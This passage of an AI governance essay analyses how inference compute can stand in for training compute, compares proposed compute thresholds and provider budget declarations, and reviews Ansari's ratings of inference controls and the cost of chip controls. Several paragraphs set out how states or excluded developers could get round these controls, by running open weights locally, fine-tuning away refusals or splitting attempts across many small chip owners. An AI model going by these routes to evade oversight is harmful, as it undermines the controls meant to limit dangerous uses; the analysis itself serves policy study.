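Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count heavy inference toward a model's training compute, but they acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding. They estimate that inference can replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute in those fields, so regulators would have to monitor every model above 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP to enforce the European threshold. At the end of 2024, hundreds of models were already above 10^23 FLOP.

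Another problem is that a model's total would depend on who was using it. K2.5 could be below the threshold for one user and above it for another who makes 10,000 attempts at a proof. Moonshot could not know about the second user, who may not have trained anything. The proposal is more practical for companies that run models for their customers, because they can see how much inference each request uses.

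A lower training threshold would avoid this problem by allowing for boosts in advance. Suppose that lawmakers want to prevent unlicensed developers from exceeding the capability of an ordinary model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and that boosts have a compute-equivalent gain of 10. The threshold must then be

10^25 / 10 = 10^24 FLOP

which is also the limit in MIRI's draft. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest the same figure for European models that learn from other models, because they estimate that this kind of reuse can save a factor of ten in training compute.

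The right margin depends on the task. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates for inference alone imply a threshold of about 10^24 FLOP for most language tasks, 10^23 for step-by-step reasoning, and 10^21 or 10^22 for tasks whose answers are easy to check. Under the standard training recipe, 10^22 FLOP is only enough to train a 9-billion-parameter model on 180 billion tokens, so a threshold that fully accounted for inference gains in mathematics and coding would restrict much ordinary research.

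Better algorithms also use up a tenfold margin, in about two years if they improve threefold a year. A lower threshold doesn't help with models that are already public, because people can keep boosting their copies. But the extra work for regulators may be manageable. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24.

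Ord considers keeping the main threshold and adding a lower one, for example at 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. He objects that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear. The lower threshold might not exempt many models, since the developers of K2.5, R1 and gpt-oss-120b all trained them to reason at length.

Caparelli Piochi proposes regulating how providers run their models. Each provider would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to the model, and support the declaration with signed technical specifications and logs. The provider would also test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Neither measure requires a research breakthrough, and the EU could add both to its code of practice.

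But a limit on each call does little to restrict repeated sampling. In the programming olympiad experiment, gpt-oss-120b wrote 5,000 programs for each subtask, and no single program needed an unusual budget. An agent can also make hundreds of calls during one task, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges. A useful declaration would have to cover the whole task, and a provider can't always tell which calls belong together.

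With an open model, the provider can only publish the information in the model's documentation, and users can exceed any budget it recommends. Testing at several budgets is still valuable because it would show whether a capability is still improving at the largest budget tested. It is especially valuable before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. But there is no natural maximum budget to test, so the tester has to guess how much compute a determined user would use and what scaffolds people might build later.

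### Controls on inference itself

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty mechanisms that governments could use to regulate inference directly. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens or tracing requests to an account. Seven verify claims about, for example, which model produced an answer. The other seven restrict use through measures such as access licences, output filters and rate limits.

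Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have components in commercial use. Every large provider, for instance, counts tokens for billing and limits how many requests a customer can send. But a regulator might not be able to rely on these components as they are. Two more mechanisms could be ready within two or three years, two need more research, and one is speculative. Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer is one of the two that need research, because generating it for a frontier model takes far too much computation.

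Ansari then rated the mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary, defined by resources and role. Against users with few resources, 13 of the 20 were adequate. Against a capable state that runs the models itself, three were partly effective and the other 17 were inadequate. Most of the mechanisms are part of a provider's service, and a state with its own data centres doesn't need that service. The partial rating for rate limits looks generous for the same reason. Ansari gave it because anyone who wants to operate at commercial scale must still use a platform, but a state with enough chips could avoid platforms.

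Even an excluded developer that isn't a state can avoid these controls by running K2.5 on its own chips, where a provider's token counts, account checks and rate limits don't apply. Ansari based the ratings on documentation from four commercial providers and treats locally run open models as a gap in coverage, so the better ratings against weaker adversaries provide little evidence about this case. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. A filter that runs separately from the model can still work after that, but only if someone else controls the computer.

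These ratings are mainly one person's judgement. A second rater independently checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The finding about states probably doesn't depend much on the exact ratings, because it follows from who controls the hardware.

Even where providers can monitor inference, governments may not want them to report everything they see. Ansari compares inspecting individual queries to surveillance of communications, and notes that it is unclear how much of this privacy laws allow. When people run open models themselves, the remaining option for governments is to control the chips.

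### One boosted task and a large fleet

How well chip controls would work depends on how much inference a developer needs. Generating a trillion tokens with a model that has 32 billion active parameters, such as K2.5, takes about

2 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP

or about 1/90 of K2.5's training compute. A trillion tokens is enough for 10,000 agent runs of 100 million tokens each, the maximum AISI allowed for one attack on its simulated network.

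Caparelli Piochi warns that the total inference compute used by agents can far exceed a model's training compute. This can happen across many users, but a single task uses far less. A task with 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each would take K2.5 about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute.

The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could generate a trillion tokens in six or seven weeks at the optimistic speed the draft assumes. Chips are often much less efficient in practice. The same work would take more than 20 years at the pace of NVIDIA's mathematical olympiad run, adjusted for K2.5's fewer active parameters. A service designed for high volume should be much faster than that run, so the true figure probably lies well inside this range.

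Across the same range, one run of 100 million tokens would need at most about 19 hours on the 16 chips if they could be kept as busy as in the olympiad run. A real run could take longer because an agent has to take its steps in order. But a fleet of agents completing 10,000 such runs a day would need between 700 and 125,000 H100s, which would cost between about $22 million and $3.9 billion at the price in MIRI's draft.

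Chip controls can therefore do much more to restrict running many copies of a model at once than using extra inference compute on a single task. They would seriously handicap an excluded developer who wanted to compete for millions of customers or run thousands of AI researchers simultaneously, but not someone who wanted one proof or working exploit.

A fleet is also harder to control than a training run that uses the same number of chips. Chips that train a model together usually have to exchange large amounts of data, but chips working on independent attempts at a problem don't have to communicate at all. A hundred owners with 16 chips each could divide up the attempts and compare results at the end. Ord expects inference to spread across more sites and providers, which would make customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls less effective at limiting who can use advanced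 AI.

However, expensive inference makes having the weights less valuable, and Ord applies this to stolen models as well as open ones. He imagines that training compute levels off at about that of GPT-5 while developers use 100 times more inference per task. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the cost of using the model at scale.

Ord makes an exception for people who need good performance on only a few tasks, such as someone seeking information that would help them obtain a chemical or biological weapon. They could pay for a lot of inference on each answer, so more models would be capable enough for them.
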